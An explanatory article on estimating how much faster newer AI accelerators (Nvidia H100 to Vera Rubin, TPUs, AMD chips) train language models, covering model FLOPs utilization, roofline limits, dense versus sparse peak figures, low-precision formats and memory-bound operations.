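# Estimating the relative training speed of AI chips from peak FLOPs, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth

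## What is estimated, and the terms it uses

Companies train large language models on accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Each new accelerator's data sheet gives the three figures that matter most for training: the arithmetic operations the chip can do per second, the bytes per second it can move to and from its own memory, and the bytes per second it can exchange with other chips. Forecasters, buyers and policy analysts usually want to turn these figures into a single number for how many times faster the new chip will train a large model than the old one.

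Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's generation for 2026, illustrates the difficulty. NVIDIA's page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, lists a peak of 17.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU when numbers are stored in 8 bits. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 of them per second.) Each GPU has 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3 TB/s of bandwidth on its links to neighbouring GPUs. For the previous generation's rack, the GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's totals work out to 5 petaFLOP/s, 8 TB/s and 1.8 TB/s per GPU. The specification ratios, which are the new figures divided by the old, are 3.5 for compute, 2.4 for memory and 1.7 for the links.

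The new chip could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.5 times faster at training, but Nvidia's projection implies a factor of 4, more than any of the three ratios. Nvidia projects that the new rack can train a 10-trillion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens of text in one month with a quarter of the GPUs. The projection's footnote doesn't give a number format. If the Rubin GPUs stored numbers in 4 bits and the older ones in 8, the compute ratio would be 7 and a factor of 4 would be unsurprising, but it would then reflect the change in format as well as the change in chip.

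### The quantity to predict

Training throughput is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a chip or cluster processes per second when training a given model. Relative training speed is the new chip's throughput divided by the old chip's. The ratio is meaningful only if both throughputs are for the same model, number of chips and number format.

The model used in a test affects how chips compare, because designers shape models to suit particular hardware. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide to comparing chips from different makers, gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its attention layers work on blocks 64 numbers wide, which suits GPUs. Recent TPUs multiply matrices in 256-by-256 grids and have to fill the remainder with zeros, so a test on that model alone would understate what a TPU can do. Google has an interest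 in this example because it makes TPUs, but the padding does waste computation.

Throughput per chip usually falls as the cluster grows and the chips spend more of each step exchanging data. Google Cloud advises running the same model on 256, 1,024 and 4,096 chips and recomputing tokens per second per chip each time.

The number format determines how many bits store each number in a calculation, which is 16 in BF16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, notes that using fewer bits increases speed but typically causes more calculation errors. Mixing formats can make a comparison misleading. Rubin's FP4 peak is 35 times the BF16 peak of the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, but Rubin's BF16 peak is 4 times the H100's.

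A chip's relative speed can change when it is measured per dollar instead of per chip. In a Google Cloud example, a made-up chip A reaches on average 0.79 of chip B's throughput and 0.60 of chip C's. If the chips cost 100, 180 and 200 dollars respectively, chip A delivers 42% more throughput per dollar than B and 20% more than C. Price also narrows the gap between two real Nvidia chips, the B300 from the Blackwell generation and the H200 from the generation before. The B300 has more than twice the H200's FP8 peak, but IFP estimates that the H200 delivers 70% of the B300's FP8 operations per dollar. The per-dollar figure is more useful to a buyer who can order more chips, while estimating what a cluster of 50,000 chips of a known type can train by next summer requires the per-chip figure.

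Throughput alone also doesn't determine how long a model takes to reach a target quality, which is what the industry benchmark MLPerf measures. A number format with fewer bits may let a chip process tokens faster but require more tokens to reach that quality. For example, if switching formats raised throughput by 50% but required 10% more tokens, training would be about 1.36 times as fast. Hardware faults also add to the calendar time. Google Cloud uses the term "goodput" for the rate of computation that advances the training, excluding stalls and recoveries from crashes.

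### One training step and the rule of six

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the cluster processes a batch of text, often several million tokens. During the forward pass, the model's layers multiply the tokens by large matrices of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to predict each next token. The backward pass works back through the layers from the prediction error to compute the gradient, which is how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Different chips process different parts of the batch, so they then exchange their gradients and average them. Finally, during the weight update, the optimizer (the rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) adjusts every parameter.

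Nearly all the arithmetic in training is in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, each layer computes the gradient for its own parameters and the gradient for its inputs, which the previous layer needs. Each gradient takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of about 6. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the same split and ignores the weight update because it happens only once per large batch.

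No chip spends a whole step at its peak speed. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the operations a model's training needs per second at the measured speed, divided by the peak FLOP/s of the chips in use. For a model with N parameters:

MFU = (6 × N × tokens per second per chip) ÷ peak FLOP/s per chip

and therefore

tokens per second per chip = (MFU × peak FLOP/s per chip) ÷ (6 × N)

Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 6 × 70 billion = 420 billion operations per token. An H100's peak in BF16 is 989 trillion operations per second (the dense figure, without the doubling that Nvidia claims for sparse matrices). At an assumed MFU of 40%, the chip performs 396 trillion operations per second, which is about 942 tokens per second. Ten thousand such chips would process 10 trillion tokens in a little over 12 days if nothing broke and MFU stayed at 40% at that scale. For models whose size is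 secret, Epoch AI reverses the calculation and estimates total operations as training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization, which gives 4.2 × 10^24 in this example.

A chip with a lower MFU can still be faster. At an MFU of 35%, a B200, the Blackwell chip for eight-GPU servers, would do 788 trillion useful BF16 operations per second, about twice as many as an H100 at 40%. Google Cloud therefore prefers to compare chips by tokens per second per chip, and uses MFU to judge how close a run comes to its hardware's limit.

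The rule of six needs care in two situations. The first is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, so N should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a widely used test model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. The second is training on long sequences, because attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in its sequence, takes more computation per token as sequences get longer, and N doesn't reflect this. Under Epoch AI's formulas for attention layers, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 does about 15% more work than the rule predicts when sequences are 8,192 tokens long, and about three and a half times as much as it predicts at 131,072 tokens. Software that skips pairs of tokens that the model isn't allowed to relate roughly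 halves the excess. Both chips in a comparison face the same extra work, so these errors affect estimates of absolute speed more than estimates of relative speed.

### Memory, networks and the roofline

An accelerator keeps the small amount of data it is computing on close to its arithmetic units. It keeps the rest, such as parameters, gradients and intermediate results, in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can pass between HBM and the processor. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years across 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023, while memory bandwidth doubled only about every 4 years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall.

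Two networks connect chips outside the package. The scale-up network joins a group of chips through very fast links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, which connects eight GPUs in a server or 72 in a rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins those groups into a cluster of thousands of chips. Bandwidth drops steeply from memory to the scale-up network, and again to the scale-out network. An H100 can move 3,350 GB/s to and from its memory, 450 GB/s in each direction over NVLink, and 50 GB/s in each direction over InfiniBand.

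The roofline model turns such figures into a minimum time. A calculation takes at least as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement:

time ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a calculation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved. Memory bandwidth is the limit if the intensity is below the chip's ridge point, and arithmetic speed is the limit if it is above. The ridge point is the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. For an H100 working in BF16, it is about 295 operations per byte (989 trillion operations per second ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second).

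Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers takes 1.1 trillion operations and at least 0.4 GB of memory traffic, an intensity of about 2,700 operations per byte. On the H100, the arithmetic takes 1.1 milliseconds and the traffic 0.12, so faster memory would not speed up the calculation. Applying a simple function to every number in a matrix is limited by memory bandwidth instead. The chip reads two bytes and writes two for each operation, an intensity of 0.25, and runs at less than a thousandth of its peak. A training step contains both kinds of calculation, and a new chip with double the FLOP/s and the same memory bandwidth speeds up only the first kind.

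The same bound applies to the networks, where it is the number of bytes that must cross a link divided by the link's bandwidth. In every case the bound is a minimum time, because it assumes that the chip computes and moves data at the same time, without gaps.

### Splitting a model over many chips

Training a 70-billion-parameter model requires several chips even if speed doesn't matter. The parameters alone take up 140 GB in BF16, and gradients need more memory, but an H100 has only 80 GB.

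In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and works on its own share of the batch. The copies average their gradients once per step so that they all make the same update. Tensor parallelism cuts the weight matrices into slices and gives each chip a slice of every layer. The chips must combine partial results several times per layer, so engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network.

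Pipeline parallelism puts the first few layers on one chip, the next few on another, and so on, and each chip sends its intermediate results to the next. Little data crosses the links, but some chips stand idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Expert parallelism, for mixture-of-experts models, puts different experts on different chips. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips must send every token's data to the chips that hold its experts and fetch the results back, which loads the network heavily.

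Large runs usually combine several of these, and the time each exchange costs depends on which link it crosses.

### Data-sheet figures for eleven chips

The figures on chip makers' pages need some conversion. Nvidia often gives totals for a board of 8 GPUs or a rack of 72. Most of its compute figures before Rubin are for sparse matrices, and Nvidia confirms in a footnote on the B200 and B300 boards that the dense figure is half. Nvidia also adds the two directions of link bandwidth together. It lists 900 GB/s of NVLink for the H100, which Lockwood writes as 450+450 in technical notes on the chip. For the GB300, the version of the B300 that goes into 72-GPU racks, Nvidia gives a rack total that works out at 1.8 TB/s per GPU, while *NVIDIA · Blackwell*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 900 GB/s for the same link. Comparing one chip's two-way figure with another's one-way figure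 puts the result off by a factor of two.

The table below uses dense peak FLOPs and bandwidth in one direction. The B200's memory figures come from NVIDIA's data sheet for the DGX B200 server (2026), and most of AMD's come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* and *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference for engineers.

| Chip | BF16, TFLOP/s | FP8, TFLOP/s | FP4, TFLOP/s | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Scale-up, GB/s each way | Scale-out, GB/s each way | Main source |
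|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | none | none | 80 | 2.0 | 300 | 25 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 450 | 50 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 450 | 50 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 8 | 900 | 50 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 | 8 | 900 | 100 | NVIDIA |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 1,500 | 225 | NVIDIA |
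| Google TPU v7 | c. 2,300 | c. 4,600 | none | c. 192 | c. 7.4 | c. 600 | – | – |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | none | 192 | 5.3 | 448 | c. 50 | *Hardware Assumptions and Units* |
| AMD MI355X | c. 2,500 | c. 5,000 | 10,066 | 288 | 8 | c. 540 | c. 50 | SemiAnalysis |
| Nvidia H20 | c. 148 | c. 296 | none | c. 96 | c. 4.0 | c. 450 | c. 50 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | c. 750 | none | none | c. 128 | c. 3.2 | c. 390 | c. 50 | IFP |

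"None" means that the chip has no hardware for the format. A "c." marks a rounded figure that is widely quoted but not taken from a specification page, and anyone basing a financial decision on one should check it with the maker. The 910C's compute and memory bandwidth are derived from IFP's statement that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth. IFP also calls the H200 "almost 6x" as powerful as the H20, the reduced Nvidia chip made to comply with US export rules, while the BF16 peaks above give a ratio of 6.7. The missing scale-out figure for the TPU matters less than it would for a GPU, because Google's scale-up network can join more than 9,000 chips.

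Compute, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth do not rise in proportion from chip to chip. Between the A100 and Vera Rubin, BF16 compute rose about 13-fold and memory bandwidth 9-fold, but scale-up bandwidth only 5-fold. The H200 has the same compute as the H100 and 43% more memory bandwidth. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's compute but faster memory, so it is slightly better than the H100 when memory bandwidth is the limit and far worse when compute is. The compute ratio also depends on the number format. Rubin has 1.6 times the GB300's compute in BF16 and 3.5 times in FP8.

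Figures for a chip that has not shipped are targets and can change. An earlier NVIDIA specification page, marked as preliminary, listed Rubin with 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Amir (2026) reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* that Nvidia quietly edited the sheet at the end of October 2026. The new values are 19.2 and 3 TB/s, with compute unchanged and the scale-out figure slightly raised, according to *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report from PCWPlus. A forecast that used the earlier values overstated Rubin's memory bandwidth by about 15% and its NVLink bandwidth by 20%.

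## Peak FLOPs: choosing the right figure and the share achieved

The simplest estimate of a new chip's training speed assumes that it will reach the same MFU as the old one. From the formula for tokens per second, the speed ratio for a given model is

speed ratio = (new MFU ÷ old MFU) × (new peak FLOP/s ÷ old peak FLOP/s)

If two chips have the same MFU, the predicted speed-up is the ratio of their peak FLOPs. For dense BF16 arithmetic, this ratio is about 3.2 from the A100 to the H100 (989 ÷ 312) and about 2.3 from the H100 to the B200 (2,250 ÷ 989).

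Comparing two chips' peak FLOPs takes a minute with their data sheets. The resulting estimate of relative training speed is wrong if the two peaks don't measure the same thing, or if model FLOPs utilization (MFU) differs between the chips.

### Which peak to use

A chip's peak FLOP/s is its number of arithmetic units, multiplied by the operations each unit does per clock cycle and by the clock rate. Lockwood's note *peak FLOPS* calculates this for the H100, which has 528 tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices). Each does 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle, and at 1.83 billion cycles per second the total is 989 teraFLOP/s. Nvidia doubles this figure for sparse matrices, in which two of every four numbers are zero, by counting the operations the chip skips. Language models normally train with dense matrices, so the doubled figure isn't relevant to their training speed.

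AMD explains in a footnote to *Supercharging AI and HPC* that it halved Nvidia's published figures before comparing them with its own. Some researchers overlook the doubling for sparsity. A table in *FastGRPO* (2025), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, lists BF16 peaks of 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100, which is the sparse figure, and 2,250 for the B200, which is the dense one. Dividing the B200 figure by the H100 figure gives a speed-up of 1.1 instead of 2.3.

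The mistake is hard to spot because each chip's sparse BF16 peak equals its dense FP8 peak. Both are 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100 and 4,500 TFLOP/s for the B200. The table below shows how much the B200's estimated speedup over the H100 can change.

| B200 figure | H100 figure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 dense, 2,250 | BF16 dense, 989 | 2.3 |
| FP8 dense, 4,500 | FP8 dense, 1,979 | 2.3 |
| BF16 dense, 2,250 | BF16 sparse, 1,979 | 1.1 |
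| BF16 dense for one die, 1,125 | BF16 dense, 989 | 1.1 |
| BF16 sparse, 4,500 | BF16 dense, 989 | 4.6 |
| FP4 dense, 9,000 | BF16 dense, 989 | 9.1 |
| FP4 sparse, 18,000 | BF16 dense, 989 | 18.2 |

Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense figure doubles the estimate, and comparing FP4 with BF16 quadruples it. The FP4 comparison isn't always a mistake, since a buyer may plan to switch formats, but even then an estimate of 9.1 is far too high, for reasons explained below.

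The table has a row for one die because a B200 package contains two. Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200* explains that the pair appears to software as a single GPU. Nvidia also sells it as one, so the package is the sensible unit. The name "GB200" can also mislead, because Nvidia uses it for a module that holds two Blackwell GPUs and a CPU. The module's sparse BF16 peak is 10,000 teraFLOP/s, about 10 times an H100's dense peak, but each GPU's dense peak is 2,500 teraFLOP/s, about 2.5 times the H100's.

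### Why matrix multiplication misses the peak

No chip reaches its peak, even when it only multiplies large matrices. One reason is that its clock can run slower than the speed used to calculate the peak. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, ran a long series of BF16 matrix multiplications on an H100 and sampled its clock a thousand times a second. The clock averaged 1,352 MHz, compared with the 1,830 MHz used to calculate the 989-teraFLOP/s peak. The GPU's power and thermal management lowers the clock under heavy load. At 1,352 MHz, an H100 would do about 731 teraFLOP/s, or 74% of the peak, even with every tensor core busy in every cycle.

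Matrix shape is another cause. A GPU computes a product in rectangular tiles, for example 128 rows high, and fills any incomplete tile with zeros. A matrix with 4,100 rows needs 33 tiles, or 4,224 rows, which adds 3% to the work. An expert in a mixture-of-experts model that receives only 300 tokens needs three tiles, or 384 rows, which adds 28%. In tests by Pedersen and colleagues on square matrices at least 4,096 wide, padding added 2–3% to the operations on average when the width was a multiple of 128 and about 5% when it wasn't. For matrices less than 512 wide, it could add more than 50%.

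Engineers therefore test many matrix shapes to find a chip's maximum achievable matrix-multiplication rate. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering dangerous material out of training data, uses 794.5 teraFLOP/s for the H100. *gpu benchmark*, by the developer mag-, lists 821 for the H100 and 788 for AMD's MI300X. The other figures below are rounded results from similar public tests.

| Chip | Dense BF16 peak, TFLOP/s | Best measured, TFLOP/s | Share of peak |
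|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | c. 270 | 87% |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 795–821 | 80–83% |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | c. 1,750 | 78% |
| Nvidia GB200 (per GPU) | 2,500 | c. 1,820 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | c. 670–788 | 51–60% |
| AMD MI355X | c. 2,500 | c. 1,570 | 63% |

The two MI300X results differ by 18%, which gives an idea of how much a result depends on the test's shapes and software. The tests are also short, so a chip may run at a higher clock speed in them than it can sustain for weeks.

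The share of peak FLOPs achieved has fallen with each generation of Nvidia chips. *Posts by Evan Masters*, a page of AMD engineering articles, also notes a widening gap between peak and achievable rates on recent hardware. However, using achievable rates instead of peaks changes the estimate only modestly, lowering the A100-to-H100 ratio from 3.2 to about 2.9 and the H100-to-B200 ratio from 2.3 to 2.2. The GB200's GPUs have the same number of cores as a B200. Their higher rated clock gives them an 11% higher peak, but their best measured rate is only 4% higher.

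### Published MFU

Training runs also fall well short of the achievable rate, mainly because chips wait for memory and for each other. *Deep Ignorance* reports an average of 558 teraFLOP/s per chip for training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 128 H100s. That is 56% of the peak and 70% of the achievable rate, among the best published results for the H100.

The table below shows each run's speed as a share of the dense peak for the number format it used. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 rows use throughputs from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), Nvidia's report on its training software. The last row is from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the US company Reflection AI describes its first open model. Google's PaLM and Meta's Llama 3 are included for historical context.

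| Model | Chips | Format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 540B (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | BF16 | c. 46% |
| Llama 3, 405B (2024) | 8,192–16,384 H100 | BF16 | c. 38–43% |
| *Deep Ignorance*, 6.9B (2025) | 128 H100 | BF16 | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B (2026 test) | 256 H100 | BF16 | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B (2026 test) | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B (2026 test) | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2026 test) | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 19% |
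| DeepSeek-V3 (2026 test) | 256 GB200 | BF16 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2026 test) | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2026 test) | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 25% |
| Beam, 501B (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | BF16 | 21% |

The first three models are dense, so every token passes through all their parameters. The others are mixtures of experts, which break the arithmetic into smaller matrices and load the network more heavily. This partly explains the lower values in 2026. Nvidia's tests are close to a best case for such models, because its engineers tuned the software for each chip and forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which doesn't happen by itself in a real run.

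Beam's training run achieved 21% of peak FLOPs in steady operation. Speed recovered slowly after each of 103 restarts, which lowered the average over all executed steps to 18%. Only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that counted towards the final model. Reflection AI trained the model on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, with 23.4 billion parameters active per token, which works out to about 13% of peak over the whole run. Applying the steady 21% to the whole period would overestimate the training compute by about 60%.

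Ordinary jobs don't do much better. Pedersen and colleagues collected the MFU of 608 training jobs that a research group at Nvidia ran on 8 to 5,888 H100s in August and September 2025. The mean was 25.1%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

Published MFU values can also be wrong or follow a different convention. One of those jobs reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips indicated 26%. The software had counted the experts' matrices at four times their real width, and the corrected MFU was 18%. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines MFU by the peak for the number format in use, as in the table. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports 86.3% for a model trained in FP4, but it divides by the BF16 peak. Dividing by the FP4 peak instead would give about 22% on a chip whose FP4 peak is four times its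 BF16 peak. Reflection AI's 21% for Beam uses a peak of 2,250 teraFLOP/s, which is for a lower-power version of the chip. With the usual 2,500 for the GB300, it becomes 19%.

Beam's values for long texts, 13.7% at 32,000 tokens and 7.7% at 512,000, need even more caution because Reflection AI doesn't count the operations inside attention. These operations made up about 2% of the total in the main run, but their share grows with text length, so part of the drop comes from leaving them out.

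### Has MFU stayed constant?

A fair test of this would train the same model on both chips, in the same format and with good settings for each. Comparing the table's entries from 2022 to 2026 isn't such a test, because the models changed along with the chips.

In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 models on the A100 and the H100, using the best way of splitting the work for each. The share of peak FLOPs achieved (MFU) fell from 59.7% on the A100 to 40.8% on the H100. Useful speed therefore rose from about 186 to 403 teraFLOP/s per chip, a factor of 2.2 rather than the 3.2 expected from peak FLOPs alone. A likely reason is that peak compute rose much more between these chips than memory bandwidth (1.7 times) or NVLink bandwidth (1.5 times).

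Constant MFU is a much better assumption for the H100 and the GB200. In Nvidia's BF16 tests of Qwen3-235B on 256 chips, MFU was 32% on the H100 and 30% on the GB200, and tokens per second rose 2.4-fold, against a predicted 2.5-fold. Memory and NVLink bandwidth at least doubled this time, so their growth was closer to that of compute.

MFU can also go up. DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 reached 19% MFU on H100s and 21% on GB200s, although the H100 cluster was four times as large, which probably lowered its MFU. The GB300 has the same FP8 peak as the GB200, so the constant-MFU estimate predicts no gain, but the GB300 processed 18% more tokens per second.

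Software also changes MFU within a chip generation. Reflection AI cut Beam's step time by 10% by replacing one normalization routine that had kept so much of the chip busy that data transfers had to wait. Early results on a new chip tend to lack improvements like this, so comparing them with mature results on the old chip understates the new chip's speed.

The constant-MFU estimate is a reasonable first guess when compute and bandwidth grow at similar rates, but it is too high when compute grows much faster. It may therefore be too high for Rubin in FP8, where Rubin's lead over the GB300 is much larger in compute than in memory or NVLink bandwidth.

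### What FP8 and FP4 speed up

Much of the growth in peak FLOPs now comes from number formats with fewer bits. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists nominal gains over BF16 of 2x for FP8 on Blackwell, 4x for FP4 on the GB200 and 6x for FP4 on the GB300.

An FP4 number can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To represent other values, the chip divides the numbers into small blocks and stores a scale factor for each block. In NVFP4, Nvidia's version of the format, a block has 16 numbers, and a second scale factor applies to the whole matrix. Before each matrix multiplication, the chip has to find the largest values, choose the scales, and round and repack the numbers. These steps take time, and BF16 training doesn't need them.

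On a GB200, Pedersen and colleagues measured large matrix multiplications at about 1.8 times the BF16 rate in FP8 and about 3.4 times in NVFP4. But current training recipes use the faster format only for multiplications by the model's weights, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. They keep the core of attention, the embeddings (which turn tokens into lists of numbers), the output layer and the optimizer in BF16 or 32-bit numbers.

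The effect on the whole step depends on the fraction f of BF16 step time that goes into the affected multiplications, and on how many times faster they become, r:

speed-up of the step = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ r)

According to Nvidia's report on its Megatron Core software, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of execution time for Llama 3 405B and under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. If these shares hold for BF16 and all the multiplications switch format, FP8 (r = 2) could make training 1.5 times as fast for Llama 3 and at most 1.3 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3. With FP4 (r = 4), the limits would be 2.1 and 1.6. The formula leaves out the time spent converting between formats, which lowers the gain, and the smaller volume of data to store and send, which can raise it.

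Measured gains from lower precision are smaller than the nominal gains. On GB200s, switching from BF16 to FP8 made both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B 1.22 times as fast. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Blackwell hardware and measured 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16 and 27,600 in FP4 with Nvidia's standard library, which is 1.5 times as fast. Custom code that merges the conversion to FP4 into neighbouring operations raised this to 37,900, or 2.0 times the BF16 speed. This is half the nominal fourfold speedup, even though the model is small and dense and suits FP4 well.

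The gain from lower precision can disappear at large scale. Pedersen and colleagues followed a mixture-of-experts run on 6,144 GB200s that combined FP4, FP8 and BF16. Engineers switched it to BF16 alone several times for debugging, and the throughput per GPU stayed roughly the same. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, but it suggests that something other than arithmetic was limiting the run.

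### FP4 pretraining at scale

The evidence that FP4 is accurate enough for large models has become much stronger. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and compared it with an FP8 version. The FP4 model's loss (its error in predicting text) stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The FP4 model scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model, and about three points lower on coding.

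Nvidia has since used the format for its released models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion. Nvidia called the Ultra run the largest demonstration of stable FP4 training to date. To estimate how much FP4 reduced accuracy, Nvidia copied the Ultra model at three points in the run, switched the copies to BF16 and trained them on another 74 billion tokens. The FP4 model's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss.

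All of this depends on keeping part of the model out of FP4. The Ultra team left the last 15% of the layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections and several other parts. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that training an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in FP4 broke down after 300 billion tokens, even with their best recipe. With the last 15% in BF16, training with the same recipe reached a trillion tokens and finished with a loss just under 1.2% above BF16's. They also found that the ranking of recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short trials are a poor guide to long runs.

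Hu's tests showed a tradeoff between speed and accuracy. One of the fastest versions processed 37,200 tokens per second, but its loss was 2.1% above the BF16 loss after up to 160 billion tokens of training. A version that kept the last four blocks of layers in BF16 finished 0.9% above the BF16 loss but processed only 27,100 tokens per second. Since loss falls slowly late in training, closing a gap of even 1% can take many extra tokens.

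Developers whose chips support smaller number formats don't always use them. Reflection AI pretrained Beam mostly in BF16 on GB300s, even though the chips' FP4 peak is six times their BF16 peak. A forecast should therefore start from the BF16 ratio and multiply it by the measured gain from a smaller format only if there is reason to expect the developer to switch. For a move from an H100 in BF16 to a B200 in FP4, the ratio of peaks is 9.1, but multiplying the BF16 ratio of 2.3 by the gain of 1.5 to 2.0 that Hu measured gives a speedup of 3.3 to 4.6. The low end is more likely for a large mixture-of-experts model.

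## Memory bandwidth: which parts of a training step wait for memory

Faster memory speeds up only the operations that wait for memory. These take up a small share of each step when pretraining a large dense model, but a larger share with smaller number formats, mixture-of-experts models or small batches.

### How many tokens a matrix multiplication needs

Suppose a chip multiplies a batch of B tokens, each represented by D numbers, by a weight matrix of D by F numbers. This takes 2BDF operations. In BF16, the chip reads 2BD bytes for the tokens and 2DF bytes for the weights, and writes 2BF bytes of results. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook by Google DeepMind engineers, derives the arithmetic intensity from these counts:

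intensity = BDF ÷ (BD + DF + BF)

If B is much smaller than D and F, the weights make up nearly all of the traffic. The intensity is then about B operations per byte, because each weight takes two bytes to load and is used in two operations per token. Compute therefore becomes the limit when B exceeds the chip's ridge point, which is peak FLOP/s ÷ memory bandwidth. Harvard Edge's *The Memory Wall* calculates a threshold of 153 tokens for the A100. The threshold nearly doubled to 295 for the H100, then changed little, to 281 (2,250 ÷ 8), for the B200. The study notes *GPUs for LLMs* attribute this small change to compute and memory bandwidth rising by similar factors.

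The approximation puts the threshold too low. With the full formula, an H100 needs 318 tokens for an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix and about 700 for a 1,024 × 1,024 one. The chip also processes matrices in tiles and may load the same numbers several times, which raises the threshold further unless its cache holds them.

Halving the bits per number usually leaves the threshold unchanged, because it halves the memory traffic and doubles the peak FLOPs. An H100's threshold is 295 tokens in both BF16 and FP8. Vera Rubin is an exception. Its FP8 peak is more than four times its BF16 peak, so its threshold rises from 208 tokens in BF16 to 456 in FP8.

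Pretraining easily exceeds these thresholds because the training text already contains every token, which lets the chip process thousands of them together. In an example from How To Scale Your Model, 128 GPUs share a batch of 512 texts of 4,096 tokens each, so each GPU gets about 16,000 tokens, 55 times the H100's threshold.

Generating text is different because a model needs each token before it can compute the next. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 GB in BF16. To generate one token for one user, an H100 must read all 16 GB, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only 0.016 milliseconds. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each read of the weights for all of them, but imec's *What is your GPU waiting for?* explains that it must still read a separate cache of earlier tokens for each user. Reinforcement learning alternates between generating text and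 updating the model, so it depends more on memory bandwidth than pretraining does.

### Operations that stay limited by memory

A larger batch doesn't help every operation. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) classifies normalization and element-wise operations as generally memory-bound. Normalization rescales the numbers that represent each token. Element-wise operations include activation functions, which apply a fixed nonlinear function to each number, and residual additions, which add a layer's input to its output.

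Normalization does about four operations on each number. It squares the number, adds the square to a total, and multiplies the number by a common scale and by a learned weight. In BF16 it reads two bytes and writes two for each number, so its intensity is about 1 operation per byte, whatever the batch size. Adding two lists of numbers has an even lower intensity, 0.17 operations per byte in imec's table of examples.

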